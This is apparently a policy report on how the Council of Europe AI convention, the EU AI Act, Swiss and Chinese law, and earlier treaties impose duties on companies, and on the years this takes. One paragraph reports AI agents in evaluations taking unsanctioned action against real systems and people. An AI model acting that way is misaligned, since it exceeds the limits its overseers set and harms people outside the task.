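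Under the interpretation, companies can also exclude a treaty by agreement if the treaty allows it. If their contract incorporates a treaty that does not bind China, a court may use it to decide what they owe each other, unless it conflicts with mandatory Chinese rules. Under Article 7, judges must not apply any treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. This restriction could become important in a dispute over advanced AI, which governments increasingly treat as a security matter.

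Chinese courts use treaties in business disputes in fields including trade, shipping, air transport, intellectual property and environmental protection, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Interprets International Treaties Practices in Chinese Courts*. Some treaties must still be converted into Chinese law. National Law Review's *The People's Supreme Court of China Issues Judicial Interpretation* describes an earlier interpretation that withheld automatic priority from intellectual property treaties that needed conversion. Many of these treaties set only minimum standards, so each country has to write its own detailed rules.

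The 2023 interpretation covers only foreign-related civil and commercial cases. It could help a foreign customer who sues a Chinese developer under a treaty on liability for AI. It does not apply to administrative matters, such as a regulator fining the developer, or to prosecutions.

In 2002, the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide administrative cases about international trade under Chinese laws and regulations. If a provision has several reasonable meanings, they should choose the one that fits China's treaties. Chinese law also requires penalties to have a basis in domestic rules. Only a statute can create a crime, but lesser rules can authorize administrative fines. So the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates much of the AI industry, could not fine a developer for skipping tests required by a treaty until Chinese rules had made those tests compulsory.

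## How the Council of Europe's AI convention reaches companies

The only binding treaty on AI so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments negotiated it in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It has not yet entered into force, but the EU and Switzerland have already decided how they will apply it to companies. The EU is relying on a law it had already passed, while Switzerland is drafting a new one.

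### What the convention requires of states

Article 1(2) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Most of the later articles have the same form. For example, a party must take measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy, but it decides what a company has to do.

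Article 16 comes closest to the invented testing clause. Parties must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes to it. The article does not specify when testing is appropriate, which tests are sufficient or what happens to a company that runs none. Its purpose is also narrower than that of the invented clause. Testing a recruitment system for bias clearly falls within it, but a government that wanted to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon would have to argue that the test protects the right to life or a similar right.

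Article 26 requires each party to have an independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This addresses a gap in the testing clause, but the national legislature still has to create those powers and pay for the staff. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining. Parties must settle disputes about what the convention requires by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction.

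According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wrote "adopt or maintain" so that states could rely on existing laws. Measures can include guidance, circulars, court decisions and industry agreements. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a government that wanted to ratify without passing a new statute would cite it.

### Public bodies and private companies

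Article 3(1) treats the public and private sectors differently. Parties must apply the whole convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. If a welfare office pays a company to run a system that decides who receives benefits, the convention applies in full to that system. The state is responsible under international law for complying with the convention, and the company's duties come from its contract and from national law.

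For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, a government must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the convention's substantive duties. The government may change its declaration at any time.

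To satisfy Article 3, a state must do more than acknowledge that private AI systems carry risks. But the explanatory report allows administrative and voluntary measures and does not necessarily call for new legislation, so a government might rely on a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore. The drafters expected governments that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time.

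The two options may differ less in practice than they seem to. Chapters II to VI mostly require parties to take measures of some kind, so a government that applies them to companies still chooses which measures to take, and neither declaration specifies which tests a developer must run.

#### How the drafts changed

Earlier drafts of the treaty addressed companies more directly. The first, published in June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. It defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject", and gave AI subjects rights such as access to records and review by a human. Yet a feasibility study of December 2020 had suggested a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states to work out the details. The reasons given were that detailed duties might be premature, more states would join a framework convention, and rigid rules might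 obstruct innovation.

The July 2023 draft dropped these definitions, the rights attached to them and the equal treatment of private actors, and none of them was restored. Negotiators also dropped an early scheme of risk levels that would have led to bans on some systems. The final text only requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

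The committee negotiated in confidence, and the published drafts do not identify which states asked for these changes. The Bundesamt für Justiz, whose staff belonged to the Swiss delegation, reports that Article 3 was a compromise between states that wanted to include the private sector and states that did not. Critics may be right to blame the participation of the United States and other non-members for weakening the safeguards, but outsiders cannot document this.

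The 2022 draft would also have needed national laws. Some of its articles required states to "ensure" a result, and a dualist state would have had to enact those articles in any case. The draft's main advantage was that governments could not have chosen a looser standard for companies.

#### What the convention leaves out

Article 3(3) of the convention exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a powerful model and study it internally for months without the convention requiring its government to act.

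The exception for risky testing could become important. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed tests in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The convention would probably cover a test that exposes strangers' private data, but probably not a model that stays inside a secure laboratory, however capable it is. Under the explanatory report, if the developer later releases that model, its design and development should in principle comply as well.

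Under the other exemption, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the convention altogether. If a developer sells the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, only the public's use is clearly covered.

### The EU's use of the AI Act

The EU became the first to ratify the convention, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On the same day, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors by implementing its 2024 AI Act. The declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It adds that other EU laws may also contribute.

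The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national statutes to incorporate it. It has its own regulators and fines. A developer in Paris or Dublin had the same duties on 16 May 2026 as on 14 May, because they came from the act, not the convention. The EU had passed the law before ratifying the treaty, as Britain did with chemical weapons.

The AI Act also contains much of the detail that the convention lacks. It defines general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Foreign companies that offer such models in the EU must also comply, so an American developer may owe duties under the law that the EU uses to implement the convention, even though the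 United States has not ratified the convention.

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and its heaviest duties on AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. A system used in a sensitive field, such as recruitment, can fall outside that class if it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such classes, although it lets states adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. Someone harmed by a system outside the high-risk class might therefore argue that the EU had not done enough to carry out the convention.

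That argument would be hard to win in court. Even once the convention is in force, a claimant could rely only on an article that passes the *Demirel* test, and most would probably fail because they expressly call for further measures. Judges could more easily use the convention to interpret an unclear provision of the AI Act.

The EU can also amend the AI Act. If it repealed a testing duty, companies could stop testing as soon as the repeal took effect, and the other parties could only complain that the EU was no longer meeting its obligations. A party can leave the convention on three months' notice, but its companies would still have to obey any statute it had passed until the legislature repealed it.

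Only two other signatories have declared how they will treat private actors.

| Signatory | Declaration | Where a company would find its duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | The AI Act and other EU laws |
| Norway, September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | National law, which the declaration does not identify |
| Ukraine, May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures" | Measures that the declaration does not describe |

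Norway and Ukraine made their declarations when they signed the convention, before either had ratified it. Norway chose the stricter wording, but it is a dualist state, so the declaration alone imposes no duties on Norwegian companies. Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and does not specify whether companies will face a statute, official guidance or a voluntary code.

### Switzerland's new law

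Switzerland has published more of its reasoning than most signatories. In August 2024, its Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) found that the convention is generally not directly applicable, partly because Article 1(2) requires parties to adopt measures to give it effect. But the office could not rule out that a court would decide differently in a particular case, and noted that the case law might develop.

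A court would be more likely to apply the convention directly in a claim against a public authority than in one against a company. Article 15, for instance, requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. If a Swiss office refused someone benefits on the advice of such a system, a judge might hold that Article 15 entitled that person to an explanation or a hearing. A judge would be much less likely to hold that the article required a private developer to test its model, and less likely still to fine the developer for not doing so.

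The office also considered the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Council of Europe members. If a state failed to carry out part of the AI convention, the court might treat this as a breach of the state's duty to protect a human right, such as respect for private life. The judgment would be against the state and impose no duty on any company. States outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada and Japan, would not face such claims.

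#### Why Switzerland needs a statute

The office concluded that Article 164 of the Swiss constitution would require parliament to write the convention's main principles into a federal statute. The cantons would have to act instead in areas they are responsible for, such as most of education.

The office doubted that Switzerland could make full use of the freedom the convention gives states in dealing with the private sector. It understood "administrative measures" to mean instructions and circulars, which would hardly be enough to impose duties on Swiss companies, because such duties can restrict the economic freedom that the constitution protects. Voluntary measures would avoid that problem, but the office doubted that they could achieve the convention's aims without some action by the state, such as requiring companies to set up a system of self-regulation.

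It therefore assumed that parliament would apply the convention's provisions to private companies too, but only where fundamental rights already have some effect between private parties, since the convention does not extend those rights. A Swiss developer might thus be bound by a statute even though the convention would have allowed a weaker measure.

The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) announced on 12 February 2025 that the government intended to ratify the convention and amend Swiss law. The government wanted most changes to apply to particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025, according to the log of changes in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*.

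#### What existing Swiss law lacks

In October 2025 officials invited participants to a workshop on how to carry out the convention. The background papers, the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), compare the convention with existing Swiss law.

Swiss data protection law already requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data. The office found that this requirement does not satisfy Article 16 of the convention. Companies can train or use some AI systems without personal data, and the existing assessment may not cover every relevant right, such as protection from discrimination.

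Enforcement is also limited. A company that skips the assessment faces no immediate penalty. The data protection commissioner can order it to carry one out, under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 Swiss francs, and can order it to stop processing the data. But the commissioner first has to learn of the case. Companies don't have to consult the commissioner about remaining risks if they have consulted their own data protection adviser, and such consultations are very rare in the private sector.

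The convention contains no directly applicable ban on any AI system. Swiss public authorities already need a legal basis to restrict fundamental rights, so the constitution rules out some official uses of AI. This requirement does not apply to private companies. To stop employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, for example, the Swiss parliament would have to pass an explicit ban.

#### The timetable

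The Swiss government had planned to have a bill ready for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. In a consultation, cantons, political parties and interest groups comment on a draft before it goes to parliament. On 28 October 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a new date of spring 2027. The public draft will therefore come about two years after the decision to ratify. Parliament must then debate it, and citizens may demand a referendum.

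The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. It might require companies to assess more kinds of risk than they do now, but the government has not yet published the draft's terms.

Voluntary measures have moved faster. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has issued a guide that helps companies and industry associations write their own codes of conduct, with sample text at three levels of detail. The government has also discussed self-regulation with the media and energy industries to help carry out the convention. A Swiss company can follow these codes today, but ignoring the official guide does not break the law.

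### Who has signed and ratified

The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states had signed separately.

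The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027. (Some websites give November 2025 as the date of entry into force, but nobody had ratified the convention by then.)

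The United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, while Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. None of the four has ratified or declared how it will treat private actors. If they do ratify, the result for companies will depend mainly on their own laws:

- British ministers would have to lay the convention before Parliament, and would need a statute only if existing law and guidance did not already satisfy it. Because Article 3 accepts voluntary measures, they might conclude that they could ratify without placing any new duty on developers.
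- American courts would almost certainly find the main articles non-self-executing, since they instruct each party to take measures. A developer would owe nothing new until Congress or a state legislature passed a law, or an agency used powers it already had.
- Canada could make use of Article 33, under which a federal state may accept obligations in line with its own division of powers. On provincial subjects, the federal government would then only have to inform the provinces of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. This avoids the trouble that Canada had in the Labour Conventions case, but a province could still decline to regulate developers.
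- Japan has rules or guidance in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, including risk assessment and testing, but none of it is binding law. It could try to keep that approach by declaring "other appropriate measures".

China's absence is more serious, because Chinese and American companies build most of the leading models. China took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the Council of Europe invited it with the unanimous consent of the parties.

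### General-purpose models

Schwab and colleagues left the convention out of their mapping of rules on general-purpose AI because it contains no duty directed at such models. Its risk provisions cover AI systems in general. It mentions neither loss of human control nor help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the two dangers they treated as specific to advanced models. A state that signs or negotiates the convention therefore takes on no obligation specific to general-purpose models.

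The models still fall within the convention. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that generate content, and the explanatory report lists building and fine-tuning models among the activities the convention covers. A government could rely on Article 16 to justify testing rules for the companies that train the models.

But the convention does not require a government to apply those rules to a model's developer rather than to the business that uses the model. Suppose a bank builds a system on another company's model and uses it to judge loan applications. A national law might require the bank to test the system for discrimination and require nothing of the model's developer. The bank could detect unfair decisions about its own customers, but it would have little reason to check whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. The EU avoids this gap because the AI Act regulates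 models separately from the systems built on them. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they studied, though they did not include the United States or China.

The parties could make the convention more specific later. Its preamble anticipates further agreements on particular issues, and once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret and apply it. These recommendations would not bind companies, but they might influence courts, as the tobacco guidelines did in the Netherlands.

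## How long past treaties took to bind companies

The AI convention opened for signature more than two years ago and is still not in force, but waits of that length are ordinary. Four earlier treaties with well-documented dates took between 4 and 13.5 years to put enforceable duties on companies, depending partly on which national law one counts.

Each wait in the table runs from the day a government signed the treaty to the first day a company could face a penalty for not doing what the treaty called for. The Kigali Amendment had no signing stage, so its wait starts when governments adopted it. Two of the treaties have two end dates because the first national law implemented only part of the treaty.

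| Treaty and country | Signed or adopted | In force for the country | Implementing statute | Companies bound | Wait, to the nearest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, United States | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 21 October 1998 | 21 October 1998 (ban on weapons); 30 December 1999 (industry rules) | 5 years 9 months; 7 years |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards, United States | 12 June 1998 | 6 January 2009 | 18 December 2006 | 6 January 2009 | 10 years 7 months |
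| Kigali Amendment, United States | 15 October 2016 | 29 January 2023 | 27 December 2020 | 1 January 2022 | 5 years 3 months |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, United Kingdom | 17 December 1997 | 15 February 1999 | 14 December 2001; 8 April 2010 | 14 February 2002; 1 July 2011 | 4 years 2 months; 13 years 6 months |

### Chemical weapons in the United States

President Bill Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993, but its supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States ratified it the next day, four days before the treaty entered into force.

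An American chemical firm still had no new duty, because Congress had not passed the implementing statute. The Senate passed a bill in May 1997. The House attached the implementing legislation to a bill on sanctions over Iranian missiles, which Clinton vetoed in June 1998. The Senate's text became law on 21 October 1998 as one division of a large spending act. Supporters of the convention had hoped to change parts of the text in negotiations between the two chambers, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that they never had the opportunity. They objected to letting the president block "challenge inspections", which one member state can request at a site in another, and to a ban on sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. They feared that other countries would copy both provisions.

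The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* created criminal and civil penalties, so the ban on chemical weapons bound companies from October 1998. The duties that mattered to ordinary manufacturers, to report what they made and to admit inspectors, still needed regulations. President Clinton did not assign the job of writing them to the Commerce Department and other agencies until June 1999.

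Exporters had new duties slightly earlier than domestic plants. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), which restricted sales of listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The Bureau could do this under export control powers it already had. It proposed its rules for domestic plants, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), on 21 July, allowed a month for comments, and put them into effect on 30 December.

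Firms then had until 30 March 2000 to file their first declarations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives July 1997 as the treaty's deadline for that information, so the United States had been in breach for more than two years. Much of the data was old by then. The July 1999 proposal required a plant that had handled more than a set amount of certain chemicals in 1994, 1995 or 1996 to report on all three years.

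The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, had expected the American declarations sooner and had scheduled industrial inspections in the United States for 1999. Because of Congress's delay, it did not have the declarations it needed to carry them out, and it moved some of them to other countries. Governments there resented that their chemical industries were getting more inspections than American plants.

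The problem continued after the regulations were issued. The Commerce Department lacked money and staff, and it planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. It would host only one inspection team at a time and would not support industry inspections within a week of each other.

The Senate did not vote until more than four of the seven years had passed. Congress then took eighteen months to pass the statute, and the executive branch took another fourteen months to write the industry rules. Even if American courts had been able to apply the whole treaty directly, it would not have bound companies until April 1997.

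### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 1997 its board approved a model "Additional Protocol", which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, including visits at short notice and the right to take environmental samples. It covers places such as uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment plants, some of which belong to private firms.

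The United States signed its version of the Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, and the Senate approved it in March 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*, the Senate made its approval conditional on the president certifying that procedures were in force to keep inspectors away from information of "direct national security significance". Five departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to adopt rules or procedures for that purpose.

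Congress passed the necessary statute in December 2006 as part of the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, a law mainly about nuclear trade with India. The agencies needed another two years. World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* reports that on 30 December 2008 President George W. Bush sent Congress a letter certifying that the remaining changes would be in place within 180 days. The protocol took effect a week later, when the American ambassador handed the notification to the head of the IAEA.

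Several agencies wrote separate rules, so no single date applies to every firm. The table uses the day the protocol entered into force, because inspectors had no rights under it at American sites before then.

The wait was probably long partly because little was at stake for the United States. The protocol is meant to catch countries secretly building nuclear weapons, and the United States has them openly. World Nuclear News therefore calls the American protocol largely symbolic, and few senators had a reason to hurry. More would be at stake for the United States in an AI treaty, because many of the leading developers are based there, but that would also give opponents more reason to fight it.

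### The Kigali Amendment

In the case of the Kigali Amendment, Congress regulated companies before the Senate had considered the treaty. Governments adopted the amendment in Rwanda in October 2016. It extends the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners.

On 27 December 2020, Congress enacted the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, again as part of a spending package. The act requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036, from the 2011 to 2013 average. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distributes the permitted amount as tradable allowances. Congress gave the agency 270 days to write the first rules. The EPA proposed its rule on 19 May 2021 and published the final version on 5 October, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy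 Law Program. From 1 January 2022, a company could not make or import HFCs without allowances.

President Joe Biden had sent the amendment to the Senate only six weeks before that date. The Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. During the debate, a statement in the Congressional Record (2022) noted that the 2020 act already gave the government all the authority it needed to comply. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* also predicted that the vote would have little direct legal effect in the United States.

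Industry support explains much of this. Companies that make coolants and air conditioners had been developing substitutes and wanted one national timetable. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers backed the measure, and the Senate bill had sixteen Republican cosponsors. Connecticut Public (2022) described the alliance as one between Republicans who thought the cuts were good for business and Democrats who thought they were good for the climate.

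It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to the act. The act's targets closely follow the amendment's, so the negotiations in Kigali clearly shaped it. But Congress had no obligation under the amendment in 2020 and might have passed a similar law to help the industry anyway. Even with the act, five years and three months passed between the amendment's adoption and the first limits on American firms. If Congress had waited for the treaty to bind the United States, the limits would have come about a year later, and probably later still, since the rules would have had to be written after that.

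### Britain and foreign bribery

Britain ratified the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention only a year after signing it. The convention, made under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, requires its members to punish people who bribe foreign officials to win business and to hold companies liable too. Britain passed no new statute, because ministers maintained that existing law was enough, mainly three acts from 1889, 1906 and 1916 and an older common law offence.

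Members of the convention review each other's laws through a working group. In December 1999 the group did not accept that Britain complied, partly because it was unclear whether the old acts covered bribes to foreign officials. Parliament settled this in part of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, passed after the September 11 attacks. From 14 February 2002, the old offences covered foreign officials, and British courts could try British companies for bribes paid entirely abroad.

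Companies remained difficult to convict because prosecutors generally had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had taken part. This protected large firms whose directors left bribery to local agents. After examining Britain again in October 2002, the working group urged it to pass a comprehensive statute as soon as possible. A draft bill followed in 2003, but the government dropped it after a parliamentary committee criticised it heavily. *Backgrounder to OECD evaluation of UK's record on combating bribery*, by the British campaign group The Corner House, quotes a later review that found "no significant progress". British officials could not tell the reviewers when Parliament would have time for a bill.

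In 2009, the bridge builder Mabey & Johnson became the first British company convicted of bribery abroad, after pleading guilty over contracts in Jamaica and Ghana. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect on 1 July 2011. A company now commits an offence if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

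How long the convention took to bind British companies depends on which law one thinks met its requirements. The government originally said that British law complied from the start. The wait was about four years if measured to the 2001 act, and more than thirteen if measured to the Bribery Act, the first law under which prosecutors could readily convict a large company. The same disagreement could arise over the AI convention if a state ratified it relying on laws that nobody has tried to use against an AI developer.

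### Chemical weapons laws around the world

The OPCW's records cover far more countries. Since 2013 the organisation has checked the laws that members pass under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention against a list of "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants that it must declare. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them:

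- definitions of the treaty's main terms
- controls on listed chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
- the treaty's prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the criminal law to acts abroad
- a power to issue regulations
- a national authority to deal with the organisation

By March 2026, almost 29 years after the treaty came into force, 131 of its 193 members had reported laws covering all of these, according to the OPCW's latest count (OPCW, 2026). Another 36 had covered some of them. The remaining 26 had either passed no law or reported nothing to the organisation.

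Progress has also slowed. The number of members with complete laws rose from 107 in 2013 to 128 in November 2023, six more than the year before (OPCW 2023), but has risen by three since then. The last step can be quick. The Marshall Islands passed its law in September 2025, after a delegation that included three members of its parliament visited The Hague for advice in July. Other governments have had draft bills stalled for years. In July 2025, 25 of the 27 countries then without a reported law had a draft of some kind. Several governments blamed a shortage of staff and legal expertise.

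These figures rest on what governments report about themselves, so the real position may be better or worse. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's annual request. The organisation generally left the others' status unchanged, and some governments reported less complete laws than they had before. Only nine of the 27 countries without a reported law replied. Many of the 27 also have little chemical industry, so their share of the production the treaty regulates is smaller than their share of members. Missing laws would likewise be somewhat less worrying for AI, because a few countries host most of the leading developers, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules could move to a country without them.

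Keeping laws up to date has proved harder than passing them. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added new chemicals to Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, and the change became binding on all of them on 7 June 2020. Five years later the OPCW could confirm that the new list applied in the national law of only 82 countries. Another twelve were working on it, and the other 99 had not acted or had not reported. A firm in one of those 99 countries might still be free to make a chemical that its government has promised to control. A list of dangerous capabilities in an AI treaty would probably need changing much more often than a list of chemicals.

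### What research finds about delay

Political scientists have mostly studied the time from signature to ratification. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) examined many bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They found that ratification takes longer where governments face more legal hurdles. In the 2013 version, they again found general support for the idea that constraints on a country's leaders matter, though with some surprises.

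Among 270 trade agreements concluded after 1990, however, neither the number of political actors who could block an agreement nor the depth of its commitments affected how long ratification took. Perhaps governments negotiate trade deals with their parliaments in mind and avoid signing deals they cannot get approved. Findings about one kind of treaty may not hold for another.

A treaty can also wait because legislators are busy. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* argues that approving a treaty takes time senators could spend on other business, which slows even treaties with enough support. Its statistical analysis finds such opportunity costs. The cases above fit this explanation well. All three American statutes passed inside larger bills, on spending or on India, and Britain's first fix to its bribery law was part of an anti-terrorism act. If an AI treaty needs a statute,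 its timing may depend on whether a suitable bill is already moving through the legislature.

Taking part in a treaty's negotiations does not seem to make governments ratify it much sooner. Across 52 multilateral treaties made since the Cold War, governments whose diplomats were more involved were more likely to sign, but their involvement did not lead them to ratify promptly. Domestic politics had more influence on how soon they ratified.

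An AI treaty that restricted dangerous models would resemble disarmament treaties more than trade deals. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of delays in ratifying disarmament treaties, and it covers 1976 to 2020.

Research that stops at ratification cannot measure how long companies go without duties. It would count Britain as quick to join the bribery convention. It would miss the 32 months between American ratification of the chemical treaty and the industry rules. It would also record the Kigali Amendment as binding the United States after American companies had already cut production. Some states also have no signature date to count from. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* notes that many states join a treaty without signing it first,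 often because it was already in force.

The four histories in the table are an imperfect sample, since three come from one country and all four are well documented partly because something unusual happened. Treaties that parliaments implement on time attract few articles, so the sample probably leans towards long delays. Politics also explains more of the variation than constitutional law can. Under the same American constitution, Congress passed the chemical weapons statute eighteen months after the Senate voted on that treaty, but passed the HFC statute twenty-one months before the Senate voted on the corresponding treaty.

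### Whether monist states were faster

None of the four cases comes from a monist state, but the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a rough comparison, because many countries signed it within a few days in January 1993 and needed a statute to apply it to industry. Australia passed its act in early 1994, Germany in August 1994, the Netherlands in June 1995, Britain in April 1996, France in June 1998 and the United States in October 1998.

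Australia and Britain are dualist, while France and the Netherlands are usually called monist. The quickest of the six was therefore a dualist state, and France took two years longer than Britain. These dates show when the acts passed, and some took effect later, so companies may have become bound in a different order. Six wealthy countries are too few to establish an average, but France shows that a monist constitution does not guarantee speed, since its parliament still had to write the rules for chemical firms.

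A larger test would be difficult. A researcher could match the OPCW's list of the status of each member's law against Verdier and Versteeg's coding of national constitutions. However, the list does not give the date of each law, and any pattern might come from differences in wealth, administrative staff or the size of the chemical industry. The OPCW's figures on the 2020 change to Schedule 1 combine countries that applied the new list automatically with countries that amended their laws. Even separate figures would not isolate monist states, because a dualist state can get the same automatic result if its statute refers directly to the treaty's list.

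A treaty's date of entry into force can also hide differences in how long states took to approve it. Thirteen European Union members without nuclear weapons, including the monist Netherlands and dualist Ireland, shared one Additional Protocol with the IAEA. It took effect for all of them on 30 April 2004, after the last of them had approved it.

Direct applicability removes only the time needed to pass an implementing statute. The Montreal Convention on airline liability needed no such statute in the United States, but it still took almost four and a half years, from May 1999 to November 2003, to bind American airlines. Monist states can save the time a statute would take when a treaty sets out a company's duties as precisely as the Montreal Convention does, but none of the four treaties in the table was that precise.

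## Legal routes that shorten the wait

Legislatures caused much of the delay in these histories, so a government that wants to move quickly will look for a way to bind companies without a new statute. Most of the routes depend on an earlier statute. The others bind only states or rely on promises that regulators can rarely enforce.

| Route | Who acts | What it can impose on a company | Where it fails |
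|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated powers | An agency, under an existing statute | Licences, reports, bans and penalties | The statute may not cover the subject |
| Emergency powers | The US president | Bans on dealings with a foreign element | They allow no tariffs and hardly reach domestic activity |
| Executive agreements | The US president, with or without Congress | Mostly what existing statutes already allow | The president alone can rarely create new duties |
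| Automatic updating | The treaty's members, then often an agency | New technical limits | Courts may ignore informal changes |
| Provisional application | Governments | Nothing without national law | It binds only states |
| Security Council resolutions | The Council's 15 members | Nothing without national law | Any of five states can veto |
| Pledges | The companies themselves | Whatever they promise | Companies can stay out or leave |

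### Powers that a statute has already delegated

A legislature often lets an agency write detailed rules under a general statute. If that statute covers the subject of a treaty, the agency can bind companies before the treaty is in force. American export controls are the strongest example for AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology that leave the country, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts the department from most of the usual rule-making procedure, including the duty to publish a draft and wait for comments.

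The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used these powers in November 2026 to restrict remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and that it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying.

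Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work across them. Operators that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

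A licence can also carry conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) required companies seeking licences for certain chips to limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to at most half of what they shipped to American customers. The rule also required an independent laboratory to check the capabilities of every shipment before export, and applicants had to list remote users in China and several other countries.

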